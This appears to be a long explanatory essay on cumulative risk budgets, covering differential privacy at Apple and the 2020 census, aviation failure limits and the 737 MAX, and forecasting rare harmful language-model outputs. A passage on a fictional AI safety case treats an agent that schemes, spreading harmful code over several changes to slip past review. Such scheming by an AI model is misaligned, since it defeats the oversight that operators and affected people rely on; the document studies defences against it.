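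Once the hospital has published its answers, nothing a reader computes from them can add to the patients' privacy loss, either. Engineers can use this property to train a language model. They add noise at each training step and add that step's privacy loss to a running total. The finished model can then hold a billion conversations a day with no further privacy loss for the people in the training data, because the total already covers anything computed from the model. This is one of the few guarantees that doesn't depend on the number of episodes.

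The guarantee from private training covers only the training data. Anything Bob types into the assistant, and any database the assistant reads while it answers, is new data, and its privacy loss has to be counted separately. The guarantee also applies per record. If each document counts as one record and Bob's address appears in 300 of them, his privacy loss can be up to 300 times the stated ε.

### Apple's daily allowance

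Apple announced in June 2016 that it would collect some data about its customers with differential privacy. Each phone or laptop adds the noise itself, so Apple never receives the true record. Apple didn't publish its values of ε, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues decompiled the software, traced it while it ran, and changed its settings to see what happened, as described in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

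Every Mac kept a ledger, with a separate balance for each type of data. The software prepared a report for Apple every 18 hours, sent only as many records as the balances allowed, and subtracted one for each record it sent. Tang and colleagues found these settings for the four uses that Apple had first announced:

| Type of data | ε per record | Records added to the allowance each day | Permitted ε per day |
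|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

An ε of 1 or 2 for one record is in line with the academic literature. But the software added to each user's privacy budget every day and carried over whatever was unused. The permitted total was 16 times the number of days since the user opted in, or 5,840 after a year, with no upper limit. Tang and colleagues note that links into apps didn't seem to work on the Mac yet, which lowers the real maximum to 6 a day. On the iPhone software they examined, the daily maximum was 14.

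Suppose a phone answered the same yes-or-no question about its owner every day, with an ε of 1 for each answer. Each answer would be true 73% of the time, so a single one would be weak evidence. After a month, the more frequent answer would be the true one more than 99% of the time. Apple's records were less direct than that, but a daily allowance permits this kind of accumulation, which a lifetime budget prevents.

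The ledger also counted records instead of ε. Sending a new word at an ε of 2 took one unit off the balance, the same as sending an emoji at an ε of 1. Changing the ε of a record would therefore change the privacy loss without changing the ledger. Tang and colleagues saw this happen in a test version of iOS 11, where the ε of an emoji had risen from 1 to 2 and a report could include up to ten emoji for each language instead of one. With other new types of data, the permitted loss had grown by at least 29 a day. Twice in six months, they also saw a balance on their test machine jump for reasons they couldn't explain.

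Apple's best defence is that its reports carry no user or device identifiers. Adding up the privacy losses gives a worst case, which is realistic only if somebody can tell which records came from the same person. Tang and colleagues suggest studying how much leaving out identifiers helps. However, this defence requires users to trust Apple's handling of the records, and the main attraction of adding noise on the device is that it removes the need for that trust.

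Tang and colleagues asked Apple to publish its settings, let users adjust them, and set sensible limits on privacy loss per day and over a device's lifetime. They also cited Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan's proposal for an "Epsilon Registry", which responds to the same lack of information about total losses.

### One budget for the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau chose its privacy budget before it published anything. The law forbids it to publish data that identify a person, and since 1990 it had protected census tables partly by swapping some records between places. For 2020, it replaced swapping with differential privacy. A program took noisy measurements of the census records at eight geographic levels, down to single blocks, counted each against that budget, and turned the results into consistent tables.

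The Bureau raised the privacy budget after users complained. Its first trial data, made from 2010 records, had a total ε of 4.0 for the tables about people and 0.5 for those about housing. Users found serious distortions in small areas and in figures on race, according to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*. The Bureau then set a target that, in places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within 5 percentage points of the recorded share at least 95% of the time. After more than 600 trial runs, it raised the budget to 10.3 for people and 1.9 for housing, according to its announcement, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021).

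That changes the guarantee considerably. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's census form contains a particular answer, the published tables could raise that to at most 36% with an ε of 4.0, and to at most 99.7% with an ε of 10.3. A real attacker would probably fall far short of these limits, but differential privacy guarantees only the limits.

Alabama sued to stop the method, arguing that it would make the data inaccurate. Steven Ruggles, a demographer who had objected to the errors in earlier versions, said the final ε was too high to offer much privacy, News Center Maine reported. Both complaints are reasonable, since ε sets both the error and the protection. The noise also produced absurd results. *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census*, from the population research organisation PRB, mentions blocks with resident children but no adults, and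 areas with more occupied households than people. PRB advises users to combine small areas, which removes most of these errors.

The single budget also didn't cover everything the Bureau published. The Bureau published each state's total population exactly, because those totals decide how many seats a state gets in Congress, and left them out of the accounting. It later released other tables with their own budgets. The Bureau explains in *New Papers, Code, and Findings for 2020 Census Data Products* that the overall protection depends on the sum of ρ across all the releases. Readers have to add up the budgets themselves to get the total, but with swapping they couldn't calculate a total at all, because the Bureau kept the details secret.

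Methods for calculating the total privacy loss have since improved. *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private* (2024) recalculates it from the same published settings and finds that the census used only 86% to 92% of its stated budget at each geographic level. At state level, for example, the true ε is 10.13, not 11.07. The Bureau could therefore have given the same privacy guarantee with slightly less noise.

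An order from the Department of Commerce, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June, now bars the Bureau from adding noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must protect people mainly by *coarsening*, which means rounding figures or merging categories, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau says that noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't go back to its pre-2020 method. The published 2020 tables stay as they are, and the Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027.

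Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects most people who draw voting districts to find coarsened data unusable. It also notes that a new president could revoke the order before the 2030 census. There has already been some disruption. The first results of the Bureau's yearly household survey appeared at the end of October 2026, six weeks late, and the next batch had no release date when Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* came out in November.

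Coarsening has an advantage that its critics tend to pass over. A coarse figure is true as far as it goes, while a noisy count for one block may be wrong by an amount that the reader can't see. But it comes with no rule for adding up what several tables reveal. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, which other leading researchers signed, illustrates this with a county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, and one brewery and one bottling company in each. The Bureau may not publish any single firm's number of employees, so it publishes only totals for pairs of firms. With some invented numbers, these might be:

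- 17 employees in North Bend's two firms
- 28 in South Bend's two firms
- 32 in the two breweries
- 13 in the two bottling companies
- 20 in the two firms with public shareholders, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company

Three of these totals include the North Bend brewery, and they add up to 17 + 32 + 20 = 69. That sum counts the brewery three times and each of the other firms once. All four firms together have 17 + 28 = 45 employees. The difference of 24 is twice the brewery's headcount, so the brewery has 12 employees. The other three firms' figures follow by subtraction, even though an official who checked each total separately would have approved all five.

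### Would a ledger work for other harms?

A chatbot developer might like to keep the same kind of running total for the risk of bad advice or fraud. The first obstacle is bounding the risk that each conversation adds. The hospital knows the most privacy an answer can leak because it chose the noise, and the proof holds for every database and every attacker. The developer usually has only an estimate from tests, and even the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues relies on the assumption that one of its theories is true.

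A running total also works only if the harms of separate episodes add up, and many harms don't. If each of the pharmacy assistant's conversations were scored for its own harm, the ibuprofen conversation and the warfarin conversation would both score zero, though the drugs are dangerous together. The same happens with the five brewery totals if each is scored by whether it exposes a firm on its own. Differential privacy avoids this by measuring how far a release can shift the odds between two possible databases. If two releases each leave those odds unchanged, they also leave them unchanged together.

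This suggests looking for better units for other harms. The pharmacy could give each medicine points for how strongly it promotes bleeding, keep a total for each patient, and call in a pharmacist when the total gets too high. Somebody would have to show that adding the points is valid. Some medicines multiply each other's effects, so the pharmacy might also need to assign points to pairs of medicines. Every kind of harm would need its own unit and its own evidence. Nobody has a unit for chatbot harm in general, and one may not exist.

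The proof of composition also requires fresh, independent noise for every answer. If the hospital used the same random number for a count that includes Alice and a count that leaves her out, subtracting one from the other would cancel the noise and reveal her diagnosis, though each answer would meet the guarantee by itself. The hospital can prevent this by running its random number generator properly, but a developer has no similar way to make the mistakes of a million copies of one model independent. The developer can still add up expected harms, but it can't count on the cancellation that brought the total down from 100 to 27.

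Separate organisations keep separate ledgers. Alice's hospital, insurer and pharmacy chain may all have her diagnosis in their records. If each publishes statistics with a total ε of 1, the theorem limits their combined ε for her to 3, but none of the three knows that total or can enforce a lower one. A public registry would let someone calculate the total, but it wouldn't stop any organisation from adding to it. The problem is worse for chatbots, because a user turned away by one company can go to another. A ledger shared by all the companies would have to recognise the same person everywhere, and many people would consider that intrusion worse than the harm it prevents. The ledger would also have to stay correct while many agents use it at once, a problem that *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) studies for private data.

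Finally, somebody has to be willing to stop answering questions when the privacy budget runs out. Apple's software renewed its allowance every day, and the Census Bureau raised its budget until the tables were accurate enough for drawing districts. Neither Apple nor the Bureau had to refuse a question it wanted to answer. A company whose assistant had used up its yearly budget by March would have to switch the assistant off for nine months or find a reason to raise the budget.

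## Aircraft certification and an AI safety case: dividing one risk limit

Aircraft engineers have to show that a design is safe before it carries passengers, so they divide the acceptable risk in advance and give each possible failure a fixed share. The team that designs the brakes can then work without knowing how much risk the rudder team has used. An operator with a privacy ledger instead subtracts each answer's privacy loss from one total as the questions arrive. A company that wants to use an AI agent can follow the engineers' method by setting one limit on harm and dividing it among the ways the agent might cause it.

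### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations covers the systems on large aircraft. Its latest revision, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised the criteria for flight controls, engines and other equipment. Engineers call each thing that can go wrong a *failure condition*, and the worse its effects, the rarer it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance on how to comply, gives these average probabilities per hour of flight:

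| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The British aviation authority reached it in three steps:

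1. Severe accidents of all kinds happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so such accidents should happen less than once per 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. With equal shares, each may occur at most once per billion hours.

In symbols, 10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>.

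The authority took the third step for convenience, because calculating the probability of every hazard and adding them up was, in the FAA's words, "onerous and somewhat impractical". According to *AMJ 25.1309*, the older European guidance, nobody can check the total until all the systems have been analysed together, and the authorities chose the number 100 "arbitrarily".

The result depends heavily on the figure of a hundred failure conditions. If each has a probability of at most one in a billion per hour, the union bound limits their total to one in 10 million, even if the failures depend on each other. But an aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, would have one such accident per million hours. Its systems alone would use up the whole accident rate that the British authority started from, leaving no allowance for weather or pilot error. The aircraft would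 still pass, because the rule tests each failure condition separately. In practice many conditions are probably far below their limits, so an aircraft could have more than a hundred without exceeding the total, but the only way to know is to do the sum that the authority wanted to avoid.

### What else the figure needs

The union bound holds even when failure conditions depend on each other, but it doesn't account for dependence among the failures that make up a single condition. The rule doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic condition normally needs two or more failures, and engineers multiply their probabilities. If two pumps each fail on one flight in 100,000, and fail independently, both fail on one flight in 10 billion. If a leak also disables both on one flight in a million, the probability of losing both is about 10,000 times higher. The FAA therefore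 asks for separate studies of equipment that shares a location, of outside events such as bird strikes, and of errors in design or maintenance that could affect several parts at once.

The current rule also limits the risk from failures that nobody notices. The guidance gives an example with seven combinations of failures, each of which leads to the same catastrophe. Together they would occur about 0.9 times per billion flight hours, which is within the limit, but the design still breaks the rule in two ways. One combination includes a hidden fault that is present on 4 flights in 1,000, and the limit for hidden faults is 1 in 1,000. Another hidden fault would leave the aircraft one failure from catastrophe, and that failure is about three times as likely as the rule permits.

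These extra limits on each number keep the design from depending too heavily on one estimate. The product of two small numbers can make a design look very safe, but if either number is wrong by a factor of 100, so is the product.

Suppose a fault can cause a crash only during landing, and does so on 5 landings in a billion. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk is 0.5 crashes per billion hours, which appears to meet the limit. But the FAA tells engineers to divide such a risk by one hour, however long the flight is, so the figure is 5 per billion hours and the design fails. Otherwise, a long-haul aircraft could have riskier landings than a short-haul one and still meet the same limit.

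The figures apply only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically, such as parts that wear out at a known rate. For mistakes in complex software, engineers rely mostly on a disciplined process of design, review and testing. The guidance also warns that meeting the figure doesn't prove compliance if experience shows that the failure can happen, and that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations."

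### The fleet estimate for the 737 MAX

The rule defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words as one that isn't expected to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. It also gives a number, one in a billion per hour. Whether that rate meets the definition in words depends on how many hours the fleet flies, which the rate doesn't account for.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner was built with a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018, a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor triggered the program. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA issued a safety directive on 7 November and completed an estimate of the risk to the whole fleet on 3 December, using a standard method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The FAA estimated that there could be as many as 15 more fatal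 crashes over the fleet's life if Boeing didn't correct the flaw.

One input was the fleet size, which the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a reasonable guess for an airliner, the fleet flies 360 million hours in all. Fifteen crashes would then be one per 24 million hours, a rate about 40 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

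Over the same 360 million hours, a single failure condition at the ordinary limit of exactly one in a billion per flight hour has an expected 0.36 occurrences, which means a 30% chance of at least one. The FAA accepts a calculated figure up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion, and at that level the chance is 66%. Most people would not call a failure with either probability unexpected. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, the expected number of crashes would be 36, more than twice as many as the FAA projected for the flaw in MCAS. For a fleet of 20 aircraft, about the number of Concordes built, it would be 0.15 at the same rate and hours per aircraft.

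### How the FAA used the estimate

The FAA let the MAX keep flying after making the estimate, and grounded it only after a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The decision to keep flying wasn't absurd on the FAA's own figures. The estimate of 15 crashes covered decades of flying by a fleet mostly not yet built, and assumed that nobody would fix the fault. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service, and they flew about 320,000 hours between the estimate and the second crash. At one crash per 24 million hours, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1 in 75, with about two expected deaths. An official who compares that with the disruption of grounding an airliner worldwide might decide to wait. A lifetime total can show that a fault needs fixing, but a regulator deciding whether to allow flights until then needs the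 rate for the current fleet.

That reasoning depends on the rate being right, and a crash that had a 1 in 75 chance at that rate happened. A rate that was too low is a better explanation than bad luck, though bad luck is possible. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance of a crash was about 12%.

The evidence about pilots also suggests that the risk was higher than officials believed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the crashes describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA and assumed that airline pilots would react quickly. That assumption affected certification as well as the fleet estimate, because a failure that the crew can handle belongs in a less severe class. A major failure is allowed to be 10,000 times more likely than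 a catastrophic one, so a wrong belief about pilots can change a system's limit by that much.

The refurbished sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read 21 degrees off. The repair company's tests and the installation test should have caught the error but didn't, and the cockpit alert that would have revealed it didn't work on that aircraft. An engineer might have multiplied the chances of these failures and got a tiny probability.

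In February 2019, ten weeks after the fleet estimate, the FAA's head of aviation safety told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed poor pilot performance. The "one off" claim is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 15 more crashes. According to the House Transportation Committee, both Boeing and the FAA tended to blame foreign-trained pilots and discount the design's flaws.

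Congress later told the FAA to press manufacturers to document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them, and the 2024 guidance does so. But the same guidance says that the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. Estimating a fleet's crash rate from a fault like this one still requires a number for crew errors, because the crash rate is the rate of the fault multiplied by the share of crews who can't recover.

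### A safety case for a coding agent

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) develops one for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

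The case starts by requiring the probability that the agent causes unacceptable harm over the next three months to be below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The case then divides this limit by cause. One cause is *scheming*, in which the agent intentionally and secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with the company's.

| Cause of harm | Limit | State of the argument |
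|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 10,000 | Divided in two |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate case |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Divided in two |
| – Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate case |
| – Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Divided in two |
| – – through the robots' code | 1 in 40,000 | Worked out in some detail |
| – – through RobotCorp's own systems | No number | Outlined |

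The shares at the bottom of this table don't add up. Scheming has an allowance of 1 in 40,000, and the path through the robots' code takes all of it, leaving nothing for an agent that, for example, diverts money from the company's accounts to pay for computing. Barrett and colleagues say that they haven't yet set the split between the two paths, and they present the case as a draft for testing a method. Writing the shares down still helps, because it lets a reader find an error like this quickly.

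They also require that each harmful scenario belong to exactly one branch, so that the allowances can be added. This is stricter than necessary, because the union bound still holds if a scenario appears in two branches, and counting it twice only makes the estimate too high. Leaving a scenario out is the serious mistake, because it then has no allowance and no argument. When the team compared its case with British government guidance on employees who harm their own organisation, it found several gaps, including scenarios in which an agent influences staff or helps an outsider get into the company's systems.

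The starting figure is another weak point. Concorde's regulators began with an observed accident rate, but nobody derived the 1 in 10,000, which Barrett and colleagues list as an open objection. RobotCorp could partly address this by counting how often its human programmers' code has caused such harm and requiring that the agent do no worse.

The equal split is not derived from anything either. Equal shares are a sensible default when each branch is equally hard to prove, but scheming is probably harder to test than ordinary mistakes. If the number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the allowance, and a test for scheming costs k times as much as a test for mistakes, the cheapest split gives scheming an allowance √k times that for mistakes. If k is 9, scheming would get 37.5 in a million and mistakes 12.5 in a million, instead of 25 each, and the total testing cost would fall by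 20%.

### What the three months cover

The limit applies to one company and one configuration of the agent, defined by the model version, the software around it and its permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp has repeated its checks. This is a good rule, since a safety case for one version provides little evidence about the next.

The agent works for three months, but the safety case counts harm over the whole lifetime of the products that contain its code. A robot built in March may injure somebody in 2035, and that injury counts against the allowance for March. This is the right way to count, but the company can't know for years whether it kept within the limit. Suspending the agent doesn't remove the risk either, because its code may already be in products. Barrett and colleagues add a quarantine for unshipped code and an audit, with a recall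 if necessary, for shipped products.

Each renewal allows the same risk again. If RobotCorp uses agents for ten years and justifies 40 successive periods, each with a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, the total chance of unacceptable harm can reach 0.4%. The safety case has no stated limit on the number of renewals.

### What evidence could support 1 in 40,000

Experience alone can't show that scheming causes harm in fewer than 1 in 40,000 three-month deployments. Showing this with 95% confidence would require observing about 120,000 similar deployments without a single harm, which is 30,000 years of use for one company.

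A safety case can reduce this burden by dividing the path to harm into stages. Barrett and colleagues assume that the agent is misaligned and rely mainly on two barriers. Code review has to catch harmful changes before they enter the product, and if it misses one, physical limits on the robot that software can't override have to prevent injury. If each barrier fails one time in 200 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 40,000. To show that review misses fewer than 1 in 200 attacks, testers would need to plant about 600 attacks, and review would have to catch them all. That is feasible, and a similar number of physical tests could cover the other barrier.

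The calculation has several weaknesses, though. It allows for one attempt per period, but an agent that makes 20 attempts has up to 20 times the chance of success, or up to 1 in 2,000. Testers also choose which attacks to plant, while a scheming agent would look for the kinds that review misses. Barrett and colleagues assume an agent that can spread an attack over any number of code changes, but the test they propose covers attacks spread over two to five.

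The second barrier doesn't work for every kind of harm. Hard limits on a robot's force can protect the people beside it, but a factory can still lose $10 million when its robots stop safely. For financial harm, the safety case may have to rely on review alone, and then the testers need about 120,000 planted attacks instead of 600.

The two barriers may also share a weakness. Barrett and colleagues rate this objection as serious for code review, where several tools that miss the same things are no better than one. They left it unresolved, and they mark the evidence for every part of the review process as "to be gathered". They also changed the decision that the case supports, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund the controls and tests that a later decision would need. A company could not responsibly decide more than that with this evidence.

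*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why aviation's methods don't transfer directly. Engineers can diagram an aircraft's electrical system, look up how often each part fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers also change models after release, and an AI system may fail in ways that no diagram includes. The paper recommends estimating likelihood in coarse bands, such as powers of ten, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate.

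Both 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000 lie in the band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so an assessor who can only choose a band can't tell RobotCorp's shares apart or judge whether the agent is within its half of the allowance. Dividing the limit is still worthwhile, because the team has to list the causes and say who will argue about each. But the team could trust the sum only if it estimated each branch at a tenth of its allowance or less.

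### Who holds the total

Like the limit for one re-entering satellite, RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 10,000 doesn't cap the total risk. If 10,000 companies each deploy an agent exactly at the limit, on average one of them suffers unacceptable harm every three months. No company can control that total, because none decides how many others use the model.

The supplier of the model is better placed, since it knows how many customers it has. It could set a limit of, say, 1 in 100 a year across everyone who uses the model. With 10,000 customers, each would get 1 in a million. But every new customer would shrink the others' shares. The supplier would also need to know what controls each customer runs, and customers may not want to disclose them.

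In practice, the suppliers' arguments fall well short of this. RobotCorp's team first tried to build on a published case by Google DeepMind, which argues that scheming by its model couldn't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found that the case covers only use inside Google, where Google's own oversight applies. They also interpret "severe" in that case as more than $1 billion of damage, a hundred times RobotCorp's threshold. They recommend that developers supply documents stating the conditions under which a model is safe and how it can fail, as makers of safety-critical components do in other industries. These documents would help each customer build its own case, but they wouldn't limit the total risk across all customers.

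Aviation has the same division of responsibility. The FAA says the "extremely improbable" standard is meant to keep a failure from happening on any large aircraft the rule covers. But it approves one type at a time, so each manufacturer has to show this only for its own type. If there were ten types as numerous as the MAX, each with one failure condition at the limit, the expected number of such failures would be 3.6.

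Nobody in aviation manages a total risk budget in advance, but the authorities do monitor accidents. Crashes are public, investigators usually find the cause, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of a type within days. The FAA says it keeps the Concorde figures because service has shown that the level of safety is acceptable. The 737 MAX shows that regulators can act too late, but they do eventually act. An AI agent's errors are much harder to count. If a robot injures somebody because of a line of code, the manufacturer may not know that an agent wrote it, and has no obvious reason to tell the other 9,999 companies.

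Some official definitions have a size threshold, like the re-entry rule's 15 joules. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk partly by size, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Twenty incidents that each cause $900 million in damage would fall below that threshold. RobotCorp's limit is better in this respect because it seems to cover the losses from all the agent's code over the products' lifetime. However, a law that covers only the largest events is easier to enforce.

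### Judging each release against its rivals

Developers often assess a new model by its *marginal risk*, the extra risk it adds to what people can already do with search engines and other companies' models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applied similar reasoning to safeguards, allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

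There is a strong case for judging a model by the risk it adds. If attackers can already get the same help from a free model, a company that withholds its own prevents nothing and deprives other people of its benefits. Withholding can even increase harm. If a company's assistant gives dangerous advice in 2 conversations per million and its main rival's does so in 5, every million conversations that move to the rival add three cases of dangerous advice. Added risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Researchers can give one group the new model and another the best existing tools, and compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. To estimate the absolute risk, they would also need to know how many people want to carry out such tasks and what else stands in their way.

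The trouble is that the baseline moves. Let R₀ be the yearly chance of some disaster before any of the releases, and d<sub>i</sub> the increase from release i. After n releases the chance is

R₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + d<sub>n</sub>.

A rule that each d<sub>i</sub> must be at most 0.2 percentage points limits the size of each term but not the number of terms, n. If the chance starts at 1% a year, five companies that each release four models a year could raise it to 5% within twelve months. Each release would pass because the company would compare its model with a world that already contained the earlier releases. If every company had to compare with the original 1%, the second release that added the full 0.2 points would fail.

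Total risk can rise even when each company's marginal risk is zero. Imagine that two companies offer models that give attackers the same help, and that the yearly chance of a disaster is 3% if at least one model is available and 1% if neither is. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Together, the two models add two percentage points of risk, but neither company has a reason to withdraw first.

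A promise not to increase the overall risk doesn't solve this when each company judges alone whether it is doing so. Suppose one company relaxes its safeguards slightly because a rival has none, and a third then relaxes its own because the other two have weaker ones. Each change may be too small to matter on its own, but together they lower the usual level of protection.

Aviation's figure also began as a comparison with the risks of its day, since the British authority started from the accident rate of the 1960s. But the authority then wrote the number down and regulators have kept it ever since, so a manufacturer can't get a looser limit by pointing out that a competitor's aircraft is worse. AI regulators could similarly fix the baseline at a date and count every later increase in risk against it, whoever causes it. Wisakanto and colleagues argue for estimates of absolute risk, combined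 over all the risks that an assessor examines, which such a rule would need.

A company could also limit the sum of its increments over a year instead of judging each release afresh. If each of the five companies had an allowance of 0.4 points, together they could add at most 2 points a year instead of 4. This would not settle how many companies there are, which only somebody with authority over all of them can do.

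## Forecasting how often a rare behaviour will appear after release

To cap the risk that a new model may add, developers have to estimate that risk before release. They usually estimate it from thousands of test queries, or at most a few million, and then people send the model billions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred.

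### The rule of three

Suppose each episode fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n episodes all go well is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that could plausibly give a clean test, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n episodes contain no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A bound of 1 in a million needs 3 million episodes without a failure, as before, and a bound of 1 in 10 million needs 30 million.

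A model also has to be much better than the bound to pass the test reliably. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30 million, a third of the bound, it still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30 million episodes. To pass 95% of the time, its true rate has to be about 1 in 600 million or lower.

The rule of three uses only whether each episode failed. A query that makes the model fail once in 50 attempts is much more worrying than one that never does, but a test that tries each query once will probably find no failure with either.

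### How close each query comes to failure

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this extra information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. You can estimate this probability by sending the same query many times. If the behaviour is producing one particular sentence, you can calculate the elicitation probability directly from the probability the model gives each word.

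Many queries that look safe have a small chance of eliciting a harmful response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

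Brute-force estimates use ten thousand answers per query. Angell and colleagues match these estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weighting each answer by how likely the real model was to give it. Their method requires access to the model's internals.

The highest elicitation probability in a sample grows with the size of the sample, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The highest value in a test of 1,000 queries will be about Q(1,000), and the highest among a million queries after release will be about Q(1,000,000). Jones and colleagues try to predict the second value from the first.

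### Extending a straight line

They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a line drawn through them would eventually reach impossible values, but the score has no upper limit.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood. If the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution is one of only three kinds. Jones and colleagues assume that here it is the *Gumbel* distribution, which arises when high values become rarer roughly exponentially. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds ψ is

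1 − exp(−e<sup>−(ψ−μ)/β</sup>),

where μ and β set its location and spread. For large ψ this is almost exactly e<sup>−(ψ−μ)/β</sup>, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. So if S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then in the upper tail

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

with a negative. One query in n scores above the level where S = 1/n, so −ln n = aψ + b, and the forecast score is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

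The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has the wrong sign for b, which Schwarzer and Niekum correct. Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the number of queries expected after release and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The argument for expecting a Gumbel distribution is an analogy. A model's average error falls in a regular way as developers train it for longer, and searching through more queries for the worst one resembles optimisation. This isn't a proof, so confidence in the method depends on how accurate its forecasts turn out to be.

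The following example uses invented numbers, and two points instead of ten. A developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. So one query in 100 reaches 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 reaches 0.01%. Between these two points −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a fall of one third. On a straight line, it falls by another third with every further factor of ten:

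| Queries (n) | −ln p | Level that one query in n reaches (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001%, measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01%, measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2%, forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7%, forecast |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5%, forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45%, forecast |

For the whole fleet, the developer needs the average elicitation probability over all queries. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulating many queries, using the test results for ordinary ones and the extended line for those too rare for the test to contain. In the example, the average is about 1.3 in a million. If a million people each send one query and get one answer, the developer should expect 1.3 harmful answers on average and a 73% chance of at least one. For a billion queries, the forecast is 1,300 harmful answers. More than 90% of these come from kinds of query rarer than one in 1,000,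 most of which the test never included.

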